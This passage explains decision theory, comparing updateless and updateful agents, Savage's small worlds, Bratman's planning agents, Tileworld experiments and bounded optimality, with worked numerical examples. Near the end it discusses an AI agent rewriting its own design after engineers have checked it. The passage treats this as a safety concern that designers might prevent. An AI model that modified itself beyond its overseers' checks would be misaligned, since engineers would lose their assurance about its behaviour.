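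Demski defended a broader kind of open-mindedness in 2024. Suppose the being comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same digit. If the digit had been odd, the being would have paid the agent $1,000 every week. An updateless agent that paid the first time will keep paying forever, and after two years it will have handed over $10,400 because of a possibility it knows is false. Demski considered a rule under which the agent updates on every fact after a delay, so it would pay for some time and then stop.

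The obvious objection is that the agent's earlier self would rather it never stopped. Demski answered that this assumes the earlier self had a prior worth trusting. To learn, an agent has to start with a very broad prior, which will include many absurd worlds. If it initially gave a 50% chance to a world where lizards reward anyone who updates, it might refuse every counterfactual mugging on Earth to earn the lizards' reward, however much evidence it later had that they don't exist.

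Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a concrete proposal. Suppose that an agent is working for people who want either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and that it will soon find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 to people who want rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to people who want puppies. Suppose also that people care just as much about what the agent would have done in the other case. The expected utilities are then:

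| Policy | If people want rainbows | If people want puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people want | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An ordinary updateless agent makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Geometric UDT instead treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updateful agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy with the highest product of their gains over that fallback. Here neither party can gain unless the other loses, so the agent falls back on making what people want.

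An agent using the same method would refuse to pay in a single counterlogical mugging if the parties are "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd". Paying costs the first party $100, and the second has nothing to offer it, as Demski had noticed in 2024. If the agent also expected a second mugging with the roles reversed, paying in both would gain each party $900, so they would agree to it. The agent therefore pays when the parties share the losses and gains, but not when one party bears all the losses.

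Demski admits that the method works badly if two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders. No policy can produce a gain under both, so the product of the gains is zero even for a policy that does better under every other hypothesis and no worse under those two. A broad enough set of hypotheses will contain many such pairs.

None of these proposals specifies how much mathematics the prior should contain. In *Coherent Care*, Demski counts this as a drawback of updateless decision theory. An updateful agent needs only its present beliefs, but an updateless one also needs a prior, and somebody has to decide which mathematical truths to include in it.

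## Plans and rules for agents with limited time

An agent that can't compare every policy needs a way to decide with less computation. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, reached this problem by treating a whole policy as a single decision. In his example, someone making an omelette has to decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten. The complete options are plans, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if that goes badly. "Break it into the bowl" is incomplete because the cook would still have to decide what to do if the egg spoiled the other five.

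Taken to its extreme, the principle "look before you leap" would require a person to choose one policy for the rest of their life, covering every state the world might turn out to be in. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could compare the policies, even for a picnic or a game of chess, however short the list of events and acts. His objection was not that the person might regret the choice later.

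Savage kept the "look before you leap" principle anyway. He thought that people who cross bridges when they come to them are also looking before they leap, but within a *small world*, a simplified problem that leaves out almost everything else. *Making decisions in large worlds* describes *large worlds* as those with bridges that nobody can cross in advance. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that modern Bayesians ignore the restriction to small worlds and treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

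### Choosing a small world

In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. The obvious small world gives each choice a certain outcome, but each outcome is really a gamble whose details the small world leaves out. The convertible is worth more if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would want neither car if someone in his family fell ill.

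Leaving them out is safe if the events that the small world does include have no bearing on what the outcomes are worth. Savage's condition is

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

where f and f′ are the values of any two outcomes and B is any event in the small world. Suppose next year is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, and a convertible is worth 3 to Jones if it is sunny and 1 if it rains. A ticket that wins the car in a sunny year is then worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, and a ticket that wins it in a rainy year is worth 0.5. An analyst who treats "a convertible" as one outcome with a fixed value will conclude that Jones thinks a sunny year has a probability of 75%. Jones's choices are perfectly consistent, so nothing within the small world reveals the mistake.

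Savage thought people would rarely be misled in this way, but he couldn't find a usable test. Checking the condition requires knowing what the outcomes are worth in the full world, which is the calculation the small world was supposed to avoid. He was confident about some cases, such as a lottery with numbered tickets, because the numbers have nothing to do with how useful a car is. Otherwise he left the choice of small world to judgment and experience.

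### Intentions as partial plans

Many of people's small worlds may come from their intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which an agent adopts early and fills in later. Someone who intends to buy a book after lunch may not yet have decided which route to take or whether to pay by cash or card. The intention narrows later thinking by setting a definite problem (how to get the book) and screening out options that conflict with it.

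The more detail a plan contains, the more it rules out. Spending all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan that doesn't specify how to pay. Details about the distant future are often not worth settling, since the world may change before they matter.

A partial plan fills in some entries of the policy table and leaves the rest blank. If the painting owner decides in week one to decline $60 and to hold out for $100 in week two, those decisions fix three of the seven entries and leave 16 of the 128 policies to choose from. Backward induction also eliminates policies by fixing entries, but it fixes each one only after showing that it is best. Someone making a partial plan may fix entries on a quick judgment and be wrong.

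The saving also depends on leaving settled questions alone, because an agent that reopens its plan at every step has to compare all the options again each time. But if the agent never reopens its plan, it will keep following the plan even after the bookshop has closed. Bratman's agents therefore keep their intentions by default and reconsider them only when something prompts them to.

### The filter and the override

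*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA. One component looks for ways to complete the agent's existing plans. Another proposes new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. Every proposal goes through a *filter*, which checks whether it is compatible with what the agent already intends. Compatible options go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs them against one another. The agent ignores an incompatible option unless it meets one of a list of conditions, called the *override*, in which case the agent stops to weigh it against the current plan.

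The filter must use much less computation than deliberation, or the agent would do better to deliberate about every option. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, checking only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a computer can do in polynomial time. Such a filter will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with the plan, or block one that doesn't.

For example, a repair robot sets out to fix a computer display by replacing the picture tube, and brings a new tube along.

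| What the robot finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | yes | It turns up the contrast and saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | yes | It repairs the tube, but thinking took more time than the change was worth |
| The old tube is repairable but nearly worn out | yes | It replaces the tube as planned, so the thinking was wasted |
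| A spare tube of a different kind, worse than its own | no | It loses nothing and saves time |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | no | It misses a worthwhile improvement |
| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | no | It uses the worse tube but gets to its next job sooner |

Bratman and colleagues call the robot *cautious* when it reconsiders and *bold* when it doesn't. No override can get every case right, because the robot would generally have to think about an option to know whether thinking about it is worthwhile. Cariani adds in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that an override that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

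A designer can still choose an override that does well on average. Suppose that deliberating about a new option takes ten minutes and saves an hour one time in five. Reconsidering then saves 12 minutes on average and takes 10. If it saves an hour only one time in ten, the average saving is 6 minutes, so the robot should stick to its plan. The designer might therefore have the robot reconsider whenever it could avoid using an expensive tube, but never when it is only choosing between similar tubes.

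Bratman and colleagues didn't specify what should trigger an override, and Cariani finds that most later proposals either suit only one task or take too much computation. He proposes that an agent should reconsider its plan when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no computation. Someone with tickets for a Broadway show might reconsider on hearing that a favourite singer is performing nearer home. Recognising the singer's name takes no calculation, although deciding whether to change the trip does. An option whose advantages show only after careful comparison would never trigger this override.

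### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990 to test designs like this one. In Tileworld, an agent on a simulated grid scores points by moving tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets, so a hole may vanish before the agent reaches it. Pollack and Ringuette recognised that if deliberation is simple enough, "it may be redundant to posit separate deliberation and filtering processes". Deliberation in the original Tileworld was nearly that simple, because filling holes was the only kind of goal and a hole earned the same score however the agent filled it.

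In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast. Which type did better also depended on how long planning took.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger test in which the agent had more to consider. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but this used more fuel, and it had to refuel at a filling station. It earned extra points for tiles that matched a hole's shape and could also score by building stockpiles. The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times for 80,000 clock ticks. A tick is the time the agent takes to move one square.

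The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed at every rate of change, although the difference wasn't statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. As the world sped up, its advantage grew and then shrank. Pollack's explanation is that a slow world offers few distractions and plenty of time to consider them. In a faster world, thinking takes time the agent needs for acting. In a very fast world, the agent finishes so few tasks that missing a good opportunity matters more. Making an agent more committed stopped helping beyond a certain point.

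Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents overtook the bold ones in fast worlds, but Pollack's never did. In a simple model, either pattern can result, depending on how long it takes to reconsider. Suppose that filling a hole takes ten moves of one tick each. A bold agent makes all ten moves before finding out whether the hole is still there. A cautious agent checks during every move and, as soon as the hole has gone, heads for a new one, also ten moves away. A quick check adds a tenth of a tick to each move, and a slow one adds half a tick. The next table gives the average number of holes filled in 1,000 ticks.

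| Chance per tick that the hole vanishes | Bold | Cautious, cheap checks | Cautious, expensive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 91 | 67 |
| 1% | 90 | 86 | 61 |
| 5% | 60 | 66 | 43 |
| 10% | 35 | 45 | 25 |

When checks are quick, caution helps once holes vanish often enough. When checks are slow, it never helps, because checking delays the agent so much that it loses more holes than it would by carrying on without checking. This may not fully explain why the experiments' results differed, since the two versions of Tileworld differed in other ways too.

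### Rules as coarse policies

The override gives the same response to every situation in a class, such as every case where the robot could save an expensive tube. A rule or habit does the same for ordinary acts, so it is a policy with one entry per class instead of one per history. With N histories, k classes and |A| possible acts, an agent must compare |A|^k rules instead of |A|^N policies.

The painting owner could sort the seven decision points by the size of the offer alone. This gives three classes ($60, $100 and $40), and so 2³ = 8 rules instead of 128 policies. The best of the eight is to decline anything under $100. The owner then has two chances at a $100 offer, each with probability ½, so the rule is worth ¾ × $100 = $75.

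The best policy was worth $85, which is $10 more than the rule. The rule falls short because it puts all $40 offers in one class, although the owner should decline $40 in week two and accept it in week three. The rule declines both, and since the final offer is $40 a quarter of the time, the owner loses ¼ × $40 = $10 on average. Giving the last week's $40 offer its own class recovers the $10 but doubles the number of possible rules to 16.

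If the owner has ten weeks, the same three classes still give only eight rules, but there are about 10^308 policies, too many for anyone to find the best one by listing them. "Decline anything under $100" now fails only if all nine later offers are $40, which has probability 1/512. The rule is worth about $99.80, eight cents less than the best policy.

Finding the best rule can be harder than the small number of classes suggests. An owner who looks only at the size of an offer acts like someone who has forgotten what week it is, so the rule lacks perfect recall, and backward induction no longer works in general. The owner also has to choose the classes, as poker programmers do when they group similar hands. That choice raises Savage's problem again, because measuring how much value a set of classes loses requires knowing the value of the best policy. Backward induction supplies that value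 in the painting example, but nobody knows it for most rules that people live by.

### Constrained maximisation and resolute choice

Some rules are worth having because of how other people respond to them. The philosopher David Gauthier's *constrained maximisers* follow such a rule. They cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with anyone they take to be another constrained maximiser, and defect against everyone else. *Straightforward maximisers* always defect. Constrained maximisation is a coarse policy that sorts partners into two classes, those who seem trustworthy and those who don't.

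Whether it pays depends on how well people can read one another. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Half the population belongs to each type. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise both defect, and a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time. Constrained maximisers then average

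½ × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) + ½ × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 1.3

and straightforward maximisers average 1.2. If straightforward maximisers can fool the others 30% of the time, the averages become 1.25 and 1.3, and the constraint no longer pays.

A constrained maximiser still gets 1 less on each occasion by cooperating than by not cooperating, since the partner has already judged what sort of person they are dealing with. Gauthier argues that cooperating can be rational anyway. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2022) quotes a passage in which he accepts that keeping a commitment may leave a person worse off than some alternative act would. He requires only that the person expects to do better by keeping it than if they had never made any commitment.

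Gauthier's test is a weaker requirement than updateless choice. Suppose a driver rescues a traveller stranded in a desert only after predicting that the traveller will pay $1,000 in town. Paying passes the test, because being rescued and $1,000 poorer is better than being left behind. But if an agent in counterfactual mugging applies the test after the coin has landed heads, paying fails. The agent would be $100 poorer than if it had never made the commitment, and the tails outcome that justified the commitment can no longer happen. Gauthier's test therefore seems to support commitments that turn out well for the person who keeps them, but not ones that are beneficial only on average.

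Edward McClennen's *resolute choice* goes further. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even when it would choose differently if starting afresh. McClennen contrasts this with *sophisticated choice*, in which the agent predicts what it will want to do later and considers only the plans it expects to follow. Suppose an agent learns about counterfactual mugging before the coin toss and can buy, for $20, a contract that would force it to pay. A sophisticated agent knows it would otherwise refuse to pay, so it buys the contract and expects to gain $430. A resolute agent plans to pay, does so without the contract, and expects to gain $450. McClennen argues for resolute choice on the grounds that such agents don't have to spend resources controlling their own later behaviour.

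But resolute choice holds an agent only to plans it has actually made, so it doesn't cover Nesov's version, where the agent learns of the game too late to plan for it. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have made if it had known about the game earlier.

### The charge of rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to a similar view in ethics, that people should follow rules that generally do good. He argued that following a rule is mere *rule worship* when a person can see that breaking it would do more good this time. The same objection applies to plans and dispositions that an agent adopts for its own benefit.

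A painting owner whose rule is to decline any offer under $100 should clearly make an exception for a last offer of $40. Noticing that it is the last week takes no effort, and accepting has no effect on the earlier offers. The owner should have had a rule that treated the last week differently from the start.

Exceptions to a rule are often hard to recognise. Suppose a rule does harm in 50 cases out of 1,000. A quick check correctly flags 40 of these, but it also flags 95 of the 950 cases where the rule works well, so about 70% of the flagged cases are false alarms. If wrongly breaking the rule does as much harm as wrongly keeping it, an agent with no time for a closer look should keep the rule even when the case looks like an exception. This argument justifies following a rule under uncertainty, but it doesn't apply to someone who has had time to think and knows that the rule will do harm.

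When others respond to the rule an agent follows, making an exception can remove the rule's benefit. An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging "except when the coin has landed heads" never pays, and the being won't reward it. Smart could answer that the being has already made its prediction, so handing over the $100 now gains nothing. Updateful and updateless agents disagree about whether that is a reason to refuse, and calling the payment "rule worship" doesn't settle which is right.

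In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman defends a more limited role for rules. He judges an agent's habits of reconsidering by their long-run results. If a good habit leads the repair robot not to compare two tubes, the robot acts reasonably in using the one it brought, even if the other is slightly better. But once an agent has reconsidered and found a better option, the benefits of the habit don't justify sticking to the old plan. Bratman calls this a *restricted* two-tier view. An *unrestricted* one would also let the long-run value of a habit or rule justify an act that the agent can see is worse. The restriction limits rule worship, since an agent never has to follow a plan it has reconsidered and rejected.

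Bratman thinks the restricted view is better for reflective planners like people, but conjectures that the unrestricted view may be suitable for designing artificial planners. One possible reason is that a designer has to choose a robot's override by how well it works across all the robot's jobs. Bratman and colleagues had already said that a well-designed robot shouldn't be criticized for using a slightly worse tube if comparing the tubes would have taken more effort than it was worth.

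## Does intractability count against updatelessness as a standard?

Savage called it ridiculous to choose one policy for a whole life, because nobody could compare the candidates. A critic of updateless choice can turn this remark into an argument:

1. A standard of rationality can ask of agents only what they are able to do.
2. Agents with limited computing power are unable to find the best policy.
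3. Following the best policy is therefore not the standard of rationality for such agents.

### What "able" means

The argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, David Thorstad (2022) accepts a version of it for reasoning: rationality can't require people to use decision methods beyond their abilities.

But an agent may be able to do the right thing without being able to work out what it is. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can dial the six digits that open it, but can't open it at will. Handing over $100 and folding a jack take no computation. If "able" refers only to performing acts, agents can nearly always do what the best policy prescribes, and the argument fails. The critic needs the stronger principle that rationality requires of agents only what they can work out.

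Intractability could at most excuse agents from the updateless standard in problems too large for them to solve. Kuhn poker can be solved with a linear program, and counterfactual mugging takes one line of arithmetic. The standard would therefore still apply in counterfactual mugging, the case the two sides argue about most.

Another sense of "can" concerns control. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz holds that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like those of another agent. In one example, the agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Suppose it takes one box, bets on the predictor and gets $125. With the same prediction, it would have got $175 by taking both boxes and betting against the predictor. But the agent never makes both choices at once, and changing only one would have left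 it with $25 or $75. Schwarz concludes that the better plan is irrelevant to what the agent should do at either stage.

The same reasoning counts against paying in counterfactual mugging, since the agent can no longer affect what happens on tails. That reasoning would be just as strong if the agent had unlimited computing power, so intractability doesn't strengthen it.

### Judging decisions and making them

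A defender of updateless choice can also answer that a standard for judging decisions does not have to be a method for making them. Nobody has found an exact equilibrium for limit hold 'em, but Bowling and colleagues could still measure how far their strategy fell short of one.

Thorstad gives reasons for distinguishing the two. Someone booking a hotel for a conference might take the first room they find that costs under $150 and is within five miles. This saves time and usually works well enough, but they may miss an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up in a barely acceptable one for nearly $150. Many theorists call the booking rational because it came from a sensible procedure.

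Thorstad objects that this view fails to judge the act separately from the procedure that produced it. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Answering quickly may still be a good habit. Similarly, an agent may use the best method it has and still choose an act that is a mistake by the updateless standard.

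In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth cites Demski's criterion that a theory of rationality should advise agents on how to become more rational. The updateless standard may not give agents much advice, but it gives some, because it ranks any two policies an agent can evaluate, even if the agent can't list the rest.

### Pollock's alternative

The philosopher John Pollock thought that an ideal nobody can reach is the wrong ideal. In *Against Optimality* (2006), he agrees that agents should choose plans instead of single acts. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once may damage the springs, but it is the best single act because any other single act leaves half the cargo behind. Making two trips is better, but the agent will see this only if it compares plans.

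Pollock denies, however, that the agent should look for the best plan. An office robot may prefer delivering a document to the nearer of two offices. But delivering it to the farther office and then recharging the battery has a higher expected value than the nearer delivery alone. Adding the recharge to the nearer delivery puts that plan ahead again, and such additions can continue indefinitely. Only a *universal plan*, which covers everything the agent will ever do, leaves nothing to add. An agent that notices 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would need a universal plan with 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock calls the search for such a plan a "computationally impossible ideal".

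He proposes *locally global planning* instead. The agent merges all the plans it has adopted into a *master plan* M, which doesn't mention most situations. It then considers small changes C, such as adding one plan and dropping another, and makes a change whenever

EV(M with C) − EV(M) > 0

where EV is expected value. This differs from accepting any plan that is good enough. A robot truck that has planned a stop for fuel switches to a cheaper station if it finds one, however satisfactory the first plan was.

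One of Pollock's own examples suggests that the ideal is more attainable than he thinks. A table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm reach for that block, and each block removed earns $100. Each block has an even chance of being greasy, and the arm picks up a greasy block only 10% of the time. The agent gets 300 turns and can pay $1 between turns to look at the table. A policy that covered every belief state the agent might reach would need about 10⁷⁴⁴ entries. Yet everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. The first push at a block is worth 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53 on average, while a second push at a block that is still there is worth only $8. Pollock concludes that people consider only the situations their plan might lead to. But the example also shows that people can sometimes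 find the best policy even when there are far too many to list.

Pollock's rule also doesn't settle whether to update. Suppose an agent has planned to pay in counterfactual mugging and the coin lands heads. Dropping that plan raises the master plan's expected value by $100 if the agent uses its present beliefs, but lowers it by $450 if the agent uses the probabilities it held before the toss. Pollock seems to have present beliefs in mind, since his agents revise their plans as they learn. But an agent could use the earlier probabilities and still improve its plan piece by piece, without considering every policy.

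### Updateful agents have the same problem

If intractability counted against updatelessness as a standard, it would also count against updating. Exact planning for an updateful agent with a noisy sensor is PSPACE-complete, so updateful agents can't generally meet their own standard either. Savage noted a related difficulty in a 1967 remark quoted in Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). A person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

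Drawing conclusions from evidence can be intractable by itself. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij discuss a reasoner who wants to find the most probable combination of hypotheses given some observations. Thirty hypotheses have about a billion combinations, and finding the most probable one is NP-hard in general. A critic who rejects updateless choice because agents can't compute it should therefore reject Bayesian reasoning too.

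Updateless choice can be much harder than updateful choice, as the critic might point out. With ten decisions, an updateful agent may need to visit only 1,023 points, while an updateless agent facing a predictor that reads the whole policy may have about 10³⁰⁸ policies to try. But under the principle that "ought" implies "can", this difference matters only where updateful choice is feasible and updateless choice isn't. If one would take a computer 10³⁰ years and the other 10²⁹⁰, both are infeasible.

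For an agent with perfect recall, such cases arise only in policy-dependent worlds, because elsewhere the agent can find the best policy by updating. In a policy-dependent world, the updateful agent finishes sooner because it ignores its policy's effect on the world, which makes the problem hard. That speed counts in favour of the updateful standard only if the effect is irrelevant to what the agent should do, which the two sides dispute.

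### Coming close to an ideal

An agent that can't meet a standard might still try to come close. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel defends this approach for beliefs. Ideal rationality demands certainty about every mathematical truth, but *Settling the Unsettled* notes that most people would understandably give an unproved theorem a probability of one half. Staffel argues that rationality comes in degrees, and that less irrational beliefs are generally more accurate and guide action better. In a review of *Unsettled Thoughts*, Field (2021) observes that trying to be more rational would seem futile if rationality were all or nothing.

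Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and so would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. If both probabilities fall to 0.55, the sure loss falls to 10 cents, and at 0.5 it disappears, so each step towards consistency reduces the loss.

Policies don't always improve so steadily. Suppose the being in counterfactual mugging rolls a fair three-sided die. On a 1 it asks for $100 in a red room, and on a 2 it asks for $100 in a blue room. On a 3 it pays $1,000, but only to an agent that would have paid in both rooms.

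| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never pay | $0 |
| Pay in one room only | −$33 |
| Pay in both rooms | $267 |

An agent that works out one entry of the best policy and fills in the other by updating does worse than an agent that updates throughout. Economists call this the problem of the *second best*. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy can't meet one condition for an optimum, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. Unsafe re-solving did similar damage in poker by improving one part of a good strategy in isolation.

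An agent should judge how close a policy is to the best one by its expected utility, not by how many of its entries are correct. The updateless standard ranks every policy, and it ranks never paying above paying in only one room. An agent that can settle only one entry should therefore refuse in both rooms.

Even so, getting close in value may be as hard as finding the optimum. Kwisthout and colleagues point out that finding a combination of hypotheses whose probability is near the maximum is also NP-hard. They explain that the fast, good results researchers often get from approximate methods occur only on inputs where the problem is easy, such as networks of dependencies that are close enough to a tree. Even exact computation is tractable on those networks. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that random sampling doesn't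 remove the general difficulty either.

Whether or not an agent updates, it can therefore rely on approximation only if its problems have some helpful structure. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, goes further and thinks it is a mistake to describe the human mind as approximating Bayesian rationality.

### Ranking programs

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that some program can always meet. They begin with the problem that perfect rationality causes in chess, where a program that searches until it is sure of the best move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. Asking the program to choose the best way of thinking about each move doesn't solve this, because that choice takes time too.

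They therefore rank whole programs by how well they run on a particular machine. A program l is *bounded-optimal* for a machine M if no other program that M can run has a higher value of

Σ p(E) × U(l, M, E)

where E ranges over the possible environments, p(E) is the probability of each, and U is the utility that results from running the program there.

In one example, a machine has three procedures for choosing an act, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce choices worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. A deadline will arrive at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine then acts on the best choice it has. Running only the 7-second procedure has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has an expected value of 0.25, and no other order does better. Russell later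 argued that bounded optimality is closer than earlier standards to what people informally mean by intelligence.

Bounded optimality is updateless in an important respect, since it scores a whole program in advance, using the probabilities held at the start. This makes no difference to an unlimited agent in Russell and Subramanian's model, because the environments there respond only to acts. But it can matter to a limited agent in the same model. For example, if the painting owner's machine has room only for a rule based on the size of the offer, its best program turns down $40 even when that is the last offer.

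The definition of bounded optimality also works if the environment can read the program. In counterfactual mugging, a bounded-optimal program pays. Bounded optimality then amounts to updateless choice among the programs a machine can run.

This satisfies "ought implies can" in one sense, because the machine can run the program. But the designer, instead of the agent, now has to search for that program, and the search may still be intractable. Eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

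Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for complex agents, so they define a looser version. Roughly, a program qualifies if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any other program on the original machine. They show how to build such a program without knowing the deadline in advance, by running programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. In the example with three procedures, a machine four times as fast is enough.

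### Deciding how to decide

A bounded-optimal agent doesn't have to decide how to think, because its designer has already decided that. An agent without a designer seems to face a regress. In Lipman's example, it can take $100 or choose an option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. If the agent thinks both answers are equally likely, the two options are worth the same, and learning the answer is worth up to $50. But it may not know how long the calculation will take or whether its calculator can do it. It could look for a better algorithm first, but then it has to decide how long to look.

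Lipman describes the agent's options in levels. The lowest level contains acts, the next adds ways of choosing among acts, the one after that adds ways of choosing among those ways, and so on. Each level also includes the agent's uncertainty about its new options. Infinitely many levels may not be enough, because a procedure might start with a calculation that has infinitely many possible results and follow each result with a method from a different level. Such a procedure belongs to none of those levels. Lipman proved that the construction stops producing anything new if it continues far enough beyond the finite levels. The agent's options then include every way it has of thinking further, and Lipman argues that it will choose whichever option seems best to it.

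The theorem answers the objection that a model of limited agents contradicts itself if it assumes that they choose their procedures optimally. It doesn't show how to find the complete set of options, and it takes as given how good each option seems before the agent has thought about it. No procedure in the set can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself. Thorstad doubts that such hierarchies matter much to the problems real agents face, since each extra level takes more thought and soon adds little.

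Updateful and updateless agents both have to stop the regress somewhere, using impressions they haven't checked. An updateful agent can correct those impressions later, but an updateless agent that has used them to choose its policy may be stuck with that policy, much as it may be stuck with the estimates it used to plan for observations.

### Learning before committing

Wyeth's main worry is that a bad prior can govern an updateless agent's choices indefinitely, because the agent keeps giving weight to branches that the evidence has ruled out. Ordinary Bayesian agents with reasonable priors, by contrast, tend to come to agree, because the evidence eventually outweighs where they started. If an updateless agent's prior also covers mathematics, Wyeth argues, the agent may "follow a stupid strategy forever" because of one early mathematical mistake.

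Wyeth also considers what designers want from an agent, which is for it to do well in the actual world. An updateless agent with a prior over every conceivable world would give up resources here for the sake of worlds its designers know aren't real. Wyeth therefore wants agents to keep updating at least until they know more than their designers.

Yudkowsky's reply to Soto applies here, since an ideal updateless agent's policy already covers anything it might learn. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of meeting Nesov's predictor, with the original $10,000 prize, and a 30% chance of meeting a rival who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Nesov's demand. Always paying is worth 0.7 × $4,950 = $3,465, and always refusing is worth 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000. If the agent will get reliable evidence about which predictor it faces, and the predictors take that evidence into account, it can pay when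 the evidence points to Nesov's predictor and refuse when it points to the rival. This policy is worth $6,465, and the ideal agent can adopt it before it has any evidence.

An agent with limited computing power may not think of the conditional policy in time. If it commits to always paying, it gives up $3,000 on average. It would do better to learn first, as long as the predictors don't act in the meantime.

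Wyeth suspects that updateless decision theory is "(secretly?) about computational boundedness". An agent that could review every possible commitment when it was created could make the good ones then. A bounded agent needs to honour commitments it never made because it thinks of them too late.

Wyeth's alternative is an agent that uses evidential decision theory and everything it now knows to choose a policy for the future. Decision theorists call the result "Son of EDT", meaning whatever an evidential agent would turn itself into. This agent pays in any counterfactual mugging it foresaw, but not in one it learns about after seeing the coin land heads. Wyeth thinks the real world contains very few problems of this kind, and so regards ordinary updateful evidential choice as an excellent approximation in practice.

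That conclusion may be premature, since poker opponents respond to a player's whole strategy and other drivers respond to a car's driving style. But an agent usually knows about such situations in advance, so Son of EDT could plan for them.

### Would an updateful agent rewrite itself?

Defenders of updateless choice reply that an updateful agent would stop updating if it could. Before the toss, it expects to gain $450 by rewriting itself into an agent that pays, and it would make similar changes for every other game it foresaw. If agents want to stop updating as soon as they can, there seems little point in building them to update. Demski and colleagues add that, for safety, engineers who have checked an agent's design need to know that the agent won't want to replace it.

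UDT1.1 passes this test in worlds where outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy that includes rewriting, the proof finds one that looks the same from outside but involves no rewriting. For example, a robot that plans to resolder its circuits so that it will pay could instead pretend to use the soldering iron and then pay. Both policies have the same expected utility, so rewriting gains nothing. But UDT1.1 isn't a feasible design for a powerful agent, so the proof doesn't show that a realistic updateless agent would choose not to rewrite itself.

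Wyeth accepts that an updateful agent would want to stop updating on future events, but sees no reason for it to undo the updates it has already made. Once it knows the coin landed heads, rewriting itself to pay would cost $100 and bring it nothing. The self-modification argument therefore supports an agent that is updateless from the time it rewrites itself, not one that honours commitments it would have made before it knew anything. Designers could also prevent the agent from rewriting itself until it knows roughly as much as they do.

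Wyeth concedes that Son of EDT has a similar weakness. If it can rewrite itself freely, it may do so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and so lock in a poor prior of its own. But an agent that postpones its commitments loses $450 on average for every counterfactual mugging whose coin lands in the meantime, so the best time to stop updating depends on how much it still has to learn.

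For people, Wyeth tentatively recommends a conservative version of updateless choice, with roughly everything a person knows today as the prior. Someone who adopted it would pay if a coin tossed tomorrow landed heads, but not if they already knew that the coin had landed heads yesterday.
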